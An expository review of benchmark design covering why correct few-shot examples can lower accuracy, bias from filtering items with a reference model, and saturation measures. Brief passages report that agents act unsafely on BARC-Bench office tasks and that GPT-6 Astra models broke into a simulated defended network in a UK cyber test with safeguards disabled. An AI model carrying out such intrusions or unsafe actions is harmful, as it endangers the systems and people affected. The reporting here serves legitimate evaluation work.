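Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that examples help weak models but are of little use to strong ones. *TextReasoningBench* gives this some support, but part of the difference arises because strong models have less room to improve. On the positive-or-negative task with reasoning, examples raised GPT-5.2's score by 1.0 point and Qwen3-8B's by 2.1, but reduced each model's errors by just over a fifth. The stronger model did benefit less on news topics with direct answers, where examples removed about 7% of GPT-5.2's errors and 35% of Qwen3-8B's.

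A model's strength can't explain all the results, because the same model can respond differently to examples on the same task. When Qwen3-8B had to classify questions by type, four examples raised its score by 8 points if it reasoned first and lowered it by 3 if it answered directly. Guo and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the model followed the examples too closely. But the drop is only about 15 of 500 questions, so some of it may be chance. In the materials benchmark, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest zero-shot scores on the 506 questions and still gained at least 18 points from 16 examples.

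Apparent losses in strong models may also be artefacts. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, GPT-5-nano's average score fell from 0.766 with two examples to 0.658 with eight. But 22 of its 500 predictions were missing in the first case and 88 in the second, and the scoring counted these as wrong. Leaving them out would give about 0.80 in both cases. (This is approximate, since the published scores are averages across types of question.)

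*TransMode-LLM*, by Zhang and Xu (2026), seems to contradict the advice about reasoning models. Zhang and Xu had two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, predict how people in a US survey travelled. They tested each model on four samples, and examples raised accuracy in seven of the eight cases. The examples may have helped by clarifying the labels. The options included car, van and SUV, and in early trials, models treated "car" as covering most of these vehicles.

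This is weak evidence because the paper compares the zero-shot score with the best of five few-shot scores, which favours examples even if they have no effect. The largest gain, reported as 42.9%, was a rise from 35% to 50% on the smallest sample. All the accuracies on that sample are multiples of 5%, as they would be with a test set of 20 trips, so the gain may come from just three trips. On the largest sample, o4-mini's best few-shot score was 54.0%, 3.5 points below its zero-shot score.

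Most of these findings come from models that are now old or small. The claim that worked solutions no longer help with mathematics rests mainly on open models from 2024. Lai and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or earlier, and the readability study tested only fairly small ones. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in *TextReasoningBench*, came out in December 2025.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, which Matsutani and colleagues tested on the grid puzzle in September 2026. All three improved with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 of them, so recent models can still benefit, at least on this task. But all three ran with reasoning off or set low, and none of these studies tested a frontier model from the second half of 2026 at a high reasoning setting. It's therefore unclear whether DeepSeek's warning about R1 applies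 to such models. A designer who uses one as the reference model has to compare prompts with and without examples at the reasoning setting the benchmark will use.

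## Why can a correct example fail to help?

An example can show a correct answer without showing what makes it correct. Suppose an invented ledger prompt contains two examples and then a question:

> A holds 20, B holds 5. If A holds at least 10, move 5 from A to B. Balance of B: 10
>
> A holds 40, B holds 15. If A holds at least 30, move 10 from A to B. Balance of B: 25
>
> A holds 12, B holds 6. If A holds at least 20, move 4 from A to B. Balance of B:

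The right answer is 6, because A holds too little for the transfer to go ahead. But A met the condition in both examples, so a solver who applied every transfer without checking conditions would still get the correct answers there, 10 and 25, and then wrongly answer 10 on the new question.

### Inferring which task the prompt means

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model uses the examples as evidence about which task it faces. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what the document is about. They argue that the same ability lets it infer the task from a prompt. In a simple form, the idea is

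P(answer | question, examples) = Σ P(answer | question, rule) × P(rule | examples)

where the sum runs over all the rules that the prompt might mean. P(rule | examples) is the weight that a rule has after the examples, and P(answer | question, rule) is the chance of the answer if the model follows that rule.

Consider only two possible rules for the ledger. The first is to check each condition, expecting about half to fail. The second is that the conditions are always met, so every transfer goes ahead. Suppose the instructions alone give these rules weights of 80% and 20%. Two examples in a row with a met condition have a 25% chance under the first rule and a 100% chance under the second. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the rules are now equally likely. A model that calculates perfectly would therefore solve this question 80% of the time without the examples and 50%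 of the time with them.

Two more examples of the same kind would lower this to 20%. A single example with an unmet condition and an unchanged balance would rule out the wrong rule. A designer can check for this problem by listing some plausible wrong rules and making sure each gives a wrong answer on at least one example. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which studies which parts of a rule models recover from examples, also checks whether its examples fit only one rule.

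The formula also explains why examples often have little effect. If the instructions already give the right rule a weight of 99%, the two misleading examples lower it only to 96%, and good examples can raise it by at most one percentage point. Knowing the rule also doesn't guarantee a correct calculation. Suppose a model solves 30% of long ledgers when it follows the right rule and none otherwise. Raising the weight of that rule from 98% to 100% would raise the score only from 29.4% to 30%.

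Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on synthetic text. As with larger models, the results depended on the order of the examples, and in some cases the models did better with no examples at all. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) studied how recent models combine a description of a task with examples of it. With reasoning on, four of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, made nearly the same predictions as the paper's reference predictor. With reasoning off, Opus 4.6 fell short of it. So some models can weigh examples sensibly, but they may not do so at every setting.

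This explanation is a little too flexible, though, because almost any wrong answer fits some wrong rule. To test it, researchers need to run experiments in which they change the examples and predict the results.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) reported that replacing the labels in examples with random ones often lowered accuracy surprisingly little. Much of the examples' benefit must have come from something other than correct labels, as in the later experiments with base models.

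*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities that could explain why a correct example fails to help. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and relying on knowledge from training. Task learning means picking up a new connection between inputs and labels from the examples. A model that sees film reviews marked "positive" and "negative" can recognize sentiment analysis even if the labels have been shuffled among the reviews. If the labels are "blorp" and "zind", the model has to learn from the examples which one means positive.

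Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on a wide range of classification tasks. Recognition alone gave better-than-trivial accuracy but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Learning appeared as models grew and improved steadily with more examples.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, for task recognition and task learning. Removing one group made task recognition collapse, while removing the other mainly lowered accuracy. These results are stronger evidence for the distinction than a difference in scores, because they show what fails when specific heads are removed.

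A capable model has nothing to learn from examples if the ledger's instructions already state every rule. Examples can help when the instructions leave out a rule, such as the fee, because the model has no other way to learn it.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested whether examples can do harm while remaining correct. They call an example correct if its answer is the one that the task assigns to its input. Its usefulness is a different quantity:

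usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it

A designer can check an example's correctness using only the example and the rules of the task, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the other examples and the test items. Suppose a model gets 40% of the ledger items wrong with four examples in the prompt. If removing one raises the error rate to 43%, that example was lowering the rate by 3 percentage points. If removing it reduces the error rate to 35%, the example was raising the rate by 5 points, even if its balance was right.

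The prompt in the sentiment experiment had 32 examples, and the edits reversed the meaning of a sentence while keeping most of its words. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and the label changed from positive to negative. A comparison condition replaced the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The test sentences stayed the same, and every example repeated the instruction to do sentiment analysis. The table gives average accuracy over 100 random runs.

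| Model | No examples | 32 original | 32 edited | 32 neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The edited examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 33 points, while the neutral sentences lowered it by only 4. The drop therefore came mostly from what the edited examples suggested, not from the loss of good examples. The edits also added too few words for length to explain it. The largest models in the newer families were almost unaffected.

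A model that sees 32 sentences of the form "I can't say this is wonderful", all labeled "negative", might infer that praise signals a negative label. That rule is wrong but fits every example, like ignoring the ledger's conditions. If so, these edited examples should beat the original ones when the test sentences have the same edited form, and they did for 11 of the 15 models. The exceptions included two very small models, whose scores fell further below chance. On the edited test sentences, Qwen2.5 32B scored 79.1% without examples, 37.3% with the original examples and 99.2% with the edited ones.

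Qiu and colleagues changed the examples and the test items in turn, so their results are good evidence that the match between the two matters. The results don't show that the models infer rules in the way the formula describes, and the researchers themselves call their account an explanatory abstraction.

Their logic experiment shows a more ordinary situation, in which examples mostly help. The model reads a set of facts and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The edits to the eight examples add distracting facts and shuffle the order, but leave the reasoning and the answer unchanged. These are some of the results at the hardest level:

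| Model | No examples | 8 original | 8 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Across three difficulty levels and 12 models, the original examples beat the zero-shot prompt in 33 of 36 cases, and the three exceptions were all at the hardest level. Examples that help less than others can still be better than none. At the hardest level, nine of the 12 models did better with all eight examples edited than with no examples, though one of them by only 0.3 points.

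The examples here may have produced gains by helping with format rather than logic, because the prompt asks for a structured reply with separate fields for reasoning and answer. Examples also helped with format in the work of Cheng and colleagues.

### Worked solutions to similar problems

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether five open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters benefit from worked solutions to closely related problems, which should be among the most helpful examples. For each test question, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put the solutions, with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, in the prompt. The test questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

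Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% on AIME and 1–5% on GPQA Diamond. Three examples lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and 4–8% on GPQA Diamond. Two of the models had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain their drop.

The losses with three examples may have occurred because some attempts ran out of context. The reasoning in an AIME example averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the experiments allowed at most 32,000 tokens of context. Three examples would fill more than half of that, leaving about 13,000 tokens for the model's own reasoning. One example would leave about 26,000, so this explanation is less convincing for the smaller losses with one example.

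Wang and colleagues propose two other causes. One is copying, where the model treats the new problem as if it were the one in the example. The other is a failure to transfer the method, where the model doesn't extract the example's useful approach or doesn't apply it properly. They support both with individual cases, which vary in quality.

Wang and colleagues' main case of copying involves a problem about numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The example used the same digits for a different purpose, splitting them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do those in even positions. This conclusion is true, although Wang and colleagues present it as a misapplied shortcut. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. Because the total is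 even, the difference must also be even, so it is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four digits that add up to 7, but the smallest possible sum is 10. The model may have copied the step without justifying it, but the step can't have made the answer wrong.

In a clearer case, from physics, the example shows how to find how far a particle travels before it decays. It calculates the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthens that lifetime to account for the particle's speed, and then calculates the distance. The new problem needs the same three steps, but the model left out the second.

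In another case, people choose from 16 chairs in a row, and nobody may have neighbours on both sides. This forbids three adjacent occupied chairs, but the model forbade two. Wang and colleagues classify this as a failure of transfer. Since the example was about forbidden pairs, the model could just as well have copied its rule, so the two causes are hard to tell apart even in their own cases. Reasoning models also make such mistakes without examples, so a wrong answer that resembles an example doesn't prove that the example caused it.

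They also ran an experiment that tests part of the explanation. If the model writes reasoning z and then answer y, given a question x and examples D, the probability of both is

P(y, z | x, D) = P(z | x, D) × P(y | x, z, D)

so the examples can do harm at either stage. Wang and colleagues let two models write their reasoning with one example in the prompt. They then removed the example and had the models answer from the question and that reasoning alone. Accuracy was higher than with the example present throughout, but lower than with no example at all.

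The partial recovery suggests that the example did some harm while the model was reasoning and some while it was producing its answer. The cause is still unclear, because copying and failed transfer can both spoil the reasoning, and removing the example also shortens the prompt. Replacing the example with an equally long solution to an unrelated problem would have helped separate these possibilities.

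Wang and colleagues then had models compare the two problems, extract useful ideas from the example, and solve the new problem without seeing the original solution. On AIME, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.0% to 48.0%. Taking the most common answer from three ordinary attempts, with no examples, gave 46.7%, so most of this model's improvement could have come from the extra computation. The remaining 1.3 points amount to less than half a problem on a 30-problem test.

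### Damage from the first example

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested several models that take both images and text on sorting pictures into four classes. Qwen2-VL-2B got 94% right with no examples, 43% with one correctly labelled example, 61% with two and 38% with 64. The models did not show the gradual decline that should appear as examples accumulate if long prompts were the problem.

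In three of the 11 open models, the first example caused 86–100% of the total loss in accuracy, averaged across tasks. All three kept giving valid labels, so malformed replies don't explain the loss. In two SmolVLM models, the first example caused at most 2% of the loss. Their accuracy fell gradually as malformed replies became more common. Each run used only 25 pictures, but a 51-point drop is far too large to be chance.

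This pattern strongly suggests that prompt length isn't the main cause in the three models. One small picture and its label don't make a long prompt, and adding 63 more examples did little further harm to Qwen2-VL-2B's performance. Length remains a plausible cause for the SmolVLM models.

Copying fits the first drop in accuracy well. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2-VL-2B repeated that example's label 83% of the time, whereas a perfect classifier would match it 25% of the time. If the model copied the label on 77% of the questions and answered the rest with its usual 94% accuracy, it would match the example's label about 83% of the time and be right about 41% of the time, close to the measured 43%.

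This explanation works less well with more examples, when the model repeated the latest label only about 35–42% of the time. By the same calculation, that should leave its accuracy at 78% or higher, but it was about 44–61%, so other errors must have contributed. Rostami attributes the loss almost entirely to copying the latest label, but these numbers support that only for the first example.

Even there, the model may have been confused about which picture to classify. Adding the first example takes the prompt from one picture to two, and a model that describes the wrong one would appear to copy the example's label. A text-only ledger wouldn't have this problem.

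Rostami also tested learning by replacing the class names with arbitrary words. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 31% with two examples, barely above chance, but 57% with four and 80% with 16. A designer who tried only one or two examples would have concluded that they were useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also learned arbitrary labels, yet its accuracy with the ordinary names fell from 88% without examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered. The ability to learn a new rule from examples did not protect it from losing an old one. (Rostami ran the test with the ordinary names only once, on at most 40 pictures.)

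To locate the fault, Rostami added a small set of trainable weights to one part of Qwen2-VL-2B at a time and trained only those. Training them in the part that connects vision to language raised accuracy on arbitrary labels for simple shapes from 39% to 91% with 16 examples. Training them in the early layers of the language model raised it to 96%, but training a similar number in the late layers lowered it to 8%. The results show where a repair works, which isn't necessarily where the original fault lies. Rostami also tried to produce the same failure in a robust model by training the corresponding parts, but the effect was weak and diffuse.

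Examples can still help with image tasks. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on images that contradict common knowledge. Without examples, the models often gave the correct counts for these images a probability near zero. Sixteen examples raised these probabilities substantially but barely changed those for ordinary images.

### A peak at one example

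Sometimes one example supplies everything a model is missing, and further examples only do harm. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) found this in small models they trained from scratch. Each task is a chain of letters with values, such as A = 100, B = 101 and C = 103, where a fixed addition or subtraction turns each value into the next. The models trained only on short pieces of a chain, mixed with irrelevant letters, and then had to produce the whole chain in the test.

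Without examples, the models calculated the values correctly but almost never put all the letters in the right order. One example showed the order, and accuracy rose sharply. Accuracy levelled off or declined with further examples. The models had lacked only the order, so a second example gave them no new information.

Yin and Wang suggest that the extra examples did harm because they made the prompt less like the training data. Each example contained a full chain, which was longer than anything the models had trained on. To test this, they took four settings where accuracy had declined and varied the length of the test chains. In one, the models had trained on pieces of up to three letters, and the test chains had three, four, five, six or eight letters. The extra examples did not reduce accuracy when the test chains were close in length to the training pieces, but the decline became clear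 as the gap widened.

This is stronger evidence than an after-the-fact explanation because changing the supposed cause changed the result. But the main models had only three layers and had trained only on this task. The experiment shows that accuracy can peak at one example, but it gives no reason to expect the same peak in a frontier model.

### The order of the examples and their labels

The inference formula ignores order, so the same two examples should support a rule equally well in either order. Real models often give some positions more influence, and Qiu and colleagues allow for this by giving each example a weight. Suppose 8 of 32 examples are misleading and come last, where each counts three times as much as each of the others. These 8 supply half of the total weight, although they are a quarter of the examples.

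Which positions matter most depends on the model. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 sentiment examples, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% with the edits in random positions and 58.1% with them at the end, next to the question. They conclude that smaller models are especially sensitive to recent examples. But Llama 3.1 8B, also a small model, did better with the edits at the end. With 24 edited examples, it scored 97.1% when they came last and 83.4% when they came first.

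The mix of labels can also mislead a model. If a yes-or-no version of the ledger has four examples and all four answers are "yes", the rule "always answer yes" fits them all. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, that rule no longer fits, and shuffling the order for each test item stops any one label from always coming last.

### Length or content?

Two experiments tried to separate the effect of the examples' length from that of their content, with conflicting results. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with much longer retrieved ones lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5% in one setting. Using fewer retrieved examples, to bring the prompt back to its original length, restored accuracy to about 68.1%. This suggests that length mattered, but using fewer examples also removes some content, so the test doesn't isolate length.

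*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) kept the examples in the prompt but stopped Llama 3.3 70B from using them directly, by setting its attention to them to zero at the position where it produces its answer. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the zero-shot score of 58.3%. The prompt was as long as before, so the content of the examples had probably caused the loss. But the block was incomplete, because the words of the question come after the examples and could still have carried information from them to the answer. The result also comes from a single compressed model, and the compression may have contributed.

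Together with Qiu and colleagues' edits, this is fairly good evidence that the content of correct examples can do harm by itself. The evidence for particular mechanisms is weaker. For copying, it comes from selected cases and from how often a model repeats a label. For failed transfer, it comes only from selected cases. None of these studies blocked copying while keeping the useful part of an example, which would be the direct test.

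A ledger designer can at least separate the effect of the examples' length from that of their content by running the same items with three prompts: one without examples, one with them, and one with unrelated text of the same length. If the unrelated text lowers the score as much as the examples do, length is the likely cause. If only the examples lower it, the designer should check which wrong rules also fit the examples, starting with whether any example contains a condition that fails.

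## Does a calibration hold for other models and later ones?

A designer calibrates a benchmark on the models available at the time, then uses it to score others, including models released later. This can go wrong in two ways. The choice of items may disadvantage the reference model, so its score can't be compared fairly with the others. Models may also improve so quickly that the top ones all reach the maximum score.

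### Keeping only what one model fails

An easy way to make a benchmark hard is to run a strong model on a large pool of items and keep the ones it fails. Suppose the designer of the invented ledger generates 1,000 items, and the reference model's pass rates on them are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for an average of 50%. The designer runs the model once and keeps the failures, which are about 500 items. An item with pass rate p stays in with probability 1 − p, so the remaining items are mostly ones that the model finds hard. If the model attempts them again, its expected score is

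∫p(1 − p)dp / ∫(1 − p)dp = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The score is above zero because some of the failures were bad luck.

A second model might also average 50% on the whole pool, with failures unrelated to the reference model's. The filter removes the same proportion of its easy and hard items, so it still scores 50%. The two models are equally able, yet one leads by 17 percentage points. With 500 items, the standard error of that gap is only about 3 points, so a significance test would wrongly indicate a difference in ability, and more items would make the false result look even more certain.

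In practice, the same items tend to be hard for different models. If the second model's pass rates have the same spread as the reference model's and a correlation of r with them, its expected score is 1/2 − r/6. With r = 1, it scores 1/3, the same as the reference model, and the comparison is fair. With r = 0.6, it scores 40%, so the reference model is still about 7 points behind.

Running the reference model several times gives the designer more confidence that the items are hard for it, but it makes this comparison less fair. If the designer keeps only items that the model fails k times in a row, the expected score becomes

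∫p(1 − p)^k dp / ∫(1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 2)

which is 20% for three failures. The table compares several rules, always for models with unrelated failures and evenly spread pass rates.

| An item stays in if | Score of a model used in the filter | Score of a held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model fails it once | 33% | 50% |
| The reference model fails at least two of three runs | 30% | 50% |
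| The reference model fails three runs in a row | 20% | 50% |
| At least two of three different models fail it | 42% | 50% |
| One of five models fails it, each filtering a fifth of the pool | 47% | 50% |

Filtering with a panel of models helps only if the members divide the pool among themselves. If every member had to fail every item, each would score 33%, the same as if it had been the only filter. If five models each filter a fifth of the pool, each scores 33% on its own fifth and 50% on the rest, so its disadvantage shrinks to about 3 points.

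The filtering did not use the held-out models in the last column, so the designer can compare them with one another and leave the reference model off the leaderboard. With a generator, the designer can avoid most of the problem by tuning the settings and then keeping every item it produces, as Choi and colleagues did for NOLLI.

### Filters built from 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this unfairness in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, a filtering method that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples the classifiers usually get right, and repeats the process on the rest. They filtered four language test sets separately with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on every filtered set.

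Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next. Part of this may be noise, because a few items can change the order when all the scores lie between 35 and 45%. But nearly all the models that started from the same pretrained model as the filter dropped several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall. None rose, and noise can't easily explain this pattern. The researchers had trained the tested models separately from the ones used for filtering, so a filter can put close relatives of the reference model at a disadvantage, as well as the reference model itself.

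They found a similar effect in ANLI, a test set whose human writers tried to fool a particular model. For the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large, which scored markedly below chance on the resulting items, while most other models scored at about chance.

The filters also favoured items on which human annotators disagreed about the answer. Any benchmark that selects items a model fails runs this risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invented ledger items have a wrong stored answer, and the reference model solves 90% of the other 980. It fails 98 sound items and all 20 faulty ones, so keeping only the failed items raises the faulty share from 2% to 17%. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different models in the filter to reduce the unfairness, but they note that the filter would still select contentious items.

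Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most were built to classify text rather than write it. Current models may fail on more of the same items, which would make filtering fairer, or on fewer, because developers train them for different things.

### Two benchmarks calibrated on one model

Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) used a filter of this kind for *BARC-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents can carry out ordinary office requests without doing harm. In one task, the agent has to book a meeting for a manager about an employee's poor performance without revealing the reason in a company-wide calendar. People wrote 63 of the 110 tasks, and each of those 63 had to lead GPT-5.6 Sol into an unsafe action in two of three runs. A team of models generated the other 47, which Sol had to fail "consistently".

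The benchmark scores four models and leaves out Sol, which avoids the least fair comparison. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. Astra comes from the same company as Sol and may share some of its weaknesses. If so, the filter lowered Astra's score and is unlikely to explain its lead.

The judge is a more plausible source of bias in Astra's favour, because Sol also decided which attempts were unsafe. Three human reviewers checked 300 attempts by Astra and Fable, and their majority verdict matched Sol's on 90% of them. That is fairly good agreement on single attempts, but a score that requires five safe attempts in a row is sensitive to occasional errors.

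The filter more clearly affects what the absolute scores mean. Astra did something unsafe at least once on 27.3% of the tasks. But Li and colleagues had chosen the tasks because an earlier model acted unsafely on them, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would act unsafely in everyday office work.

*EVOCOWORK*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses reference runs to label its tasks by difficulty, not to decide which tasks to discard. It has 240 office tasks, 60 each for presentations, documents, spreadsheets and work that combines them. For calibration, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each task once in each of three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Within each type, the 20% of tasks with the highest average scores were labeled Easy and the 20% with the lowest were labeled Expert, with Medium and Hard in between.

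Labelling doesn't bias the overall score, because no task is removed, but it can bias the scores within a tier. The table shows Sonnet 5's scores out of 100 in the three panel harnesses and in one that wasn't used in the calibration.

| Harness | In the panel | All tasks | Easy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | 33.9 | 84.8 | 2.3 |
| OpenCode | Yes | 32.5 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| OpenHands | Yes | 36.7 | 83.2 | 3.8 |
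| mini-SWE-agent | No | 38.1 | 80.4 | 8.5 |

The held-out harness, mini-SWE-agent, has the best score on Expert tasks and the worst on Easy ones. Sorting tasks by the panel's results would produce this pattern, because tasks on which the panel was unlucky tend to end up in Expert and tasks on which it was lucky tend to end up in Easy. The evidence is weak, though. On the 12 Expert document tasks, all three panel harnesses scored zero and mini-SWE-agent scored 8.3, the equivalent of completing one task. mini-SWE-agent also has the best overall score, so it may be a better harness.

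Liu and colleagues also tested the tiers on a different model, GLM 5.3. Its average score fell from each tier to the next in all four harnesses, so the order carried over, as it mostly did for NOLLI. The main exception was in the document tasks, where GLM 5.3 with OpenHands scored 10.4 on Hard and 21.3 on Expert. The panel had scored zero on all the Expert document tasks and some of the Hard ones, so its runs couldn't rank those tasks, and a tie-breaking rule assigned their tiers.

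### Measuring saturation

Even a fair calibration stops being useful once the top models all do equally well. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how common this is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models can't be distinguished statistically and score close to the highest level that seems attainable. They call it stagnation if the models can't be distinguished but score well below that level.

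Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a benchmark of n items:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two scores divided by a standard error. The index is 1 when there is no gap and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

Suppose the invented ledger has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 91%. The square root of 400 is 20, so the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0819) / 20), or about 0.080. R is then 0.04 / 0.080, or about 0.50, and the index is about 0.78. That is within the range of 0.7 to 0.9 that Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. They class anything above 0.9 as very high.

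The formula divides by √n, which treats 400 items as if they were 20, whereas the usual standard error divides by n. This was a practical choice, because the benchmarks studied range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n, the largest ones would nearly always appear unsaturated. But the square root isn't an estimate of how many independent items a benchmark contains, and the choice greatly affects the result. With all 400 items, the ledger's standard error is 1.8 points, the gap is 2.2 standard errors, and the index is 0.007, which counts as very low saturation. By the ordinary test, the first and fifth models are significantly different.

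When the researchers used the full n instead, the benchmarks ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

The index also doesn't measure the second half of the definition. If the top five models all scored between 2 and 3% on a 400-item ledger with very long lists of transfers, the index would be about 0.96. But those scores are near zero, and the benchmark might easily separate better models.

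### What predicts saturation?

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. "Nearly half" is a rough figure because the categories depend on the square root.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those released in the previous two years to 55% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

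Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. Using more items reduces the standard error, which lowers the index even if the gap between the models stays the same. This makes the finding weaker evidence that size keeps a benchmark useful, though it still gives designers a reason to use more items.

Several common precautions did not predict lower saturation. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the others. Fully synthetic benchmarks currently have low saturation,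 but they are recent, so it's too early to tell whether they last longer.

Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The study includes BIG-Bench Hard as an example, even though top models had reached its ceiling by early 2025. It may count BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated because it relied on public leaderboards, which often leave out new models.

### From never to always

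A benchmark can also go from too hard to too easy between one model and the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure whether models can break into a well-defended system. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

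*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models because the institute had disabled their safeguards against cyberattacks and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The successes therefore came on a somewhat easier test than the institute designed. If Sol did not have the same head start, the error may also explain part of the jump.

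A test like this resembles a single item with a very steep response curve. It separated Sol from the two newer models as clearly as possible, but it can't rank the newer two by success rate. Even after 12 successes in 12 runs, a model's true success rate could be as low as 78% (at 95% confidence).

The time and cost of successful runs can still separate models. Constantin reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A designer who records both measures from the start will be able to compare models even when they all pass.

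Large collections of questions can saturate quickly too. In December 2025, FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was still among the hardest benchmarks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on it and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models work out unfamiliar tasks.

### Harder settings and new tasks

The easiest response to saturation is to generate new items at harder settings. The ledger designer can raise d and keep the same template and verifier. But a larger item isn't always harder, as Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) found when they built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* to replace the saturated BIG-Bench Hard. One of the old tasks asked for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". The researchers first tried much longer expressions, but their reference model stayed accurate at any length because it wrote the expression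 as a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the values with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which the model couldn't simply treat as code.

The ledger could have the same problem. A model that turns the transfers into a short program and runs it correctly would solve the task at any d. The designer could forbid tools or describe the transfers in a way that is hard to turn into code, but either change would alter what the task measures. Similarly, a model that fails the revised expressions may understand logic but lack a fact about geography.

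Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones, such as sorting words by a modified alphabet, that test similar skills. They revised or replaced each task until two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini reasoning model, both scored below 70%. The new prompts are about six times as long as the old ones, and guessing produces lower scores.

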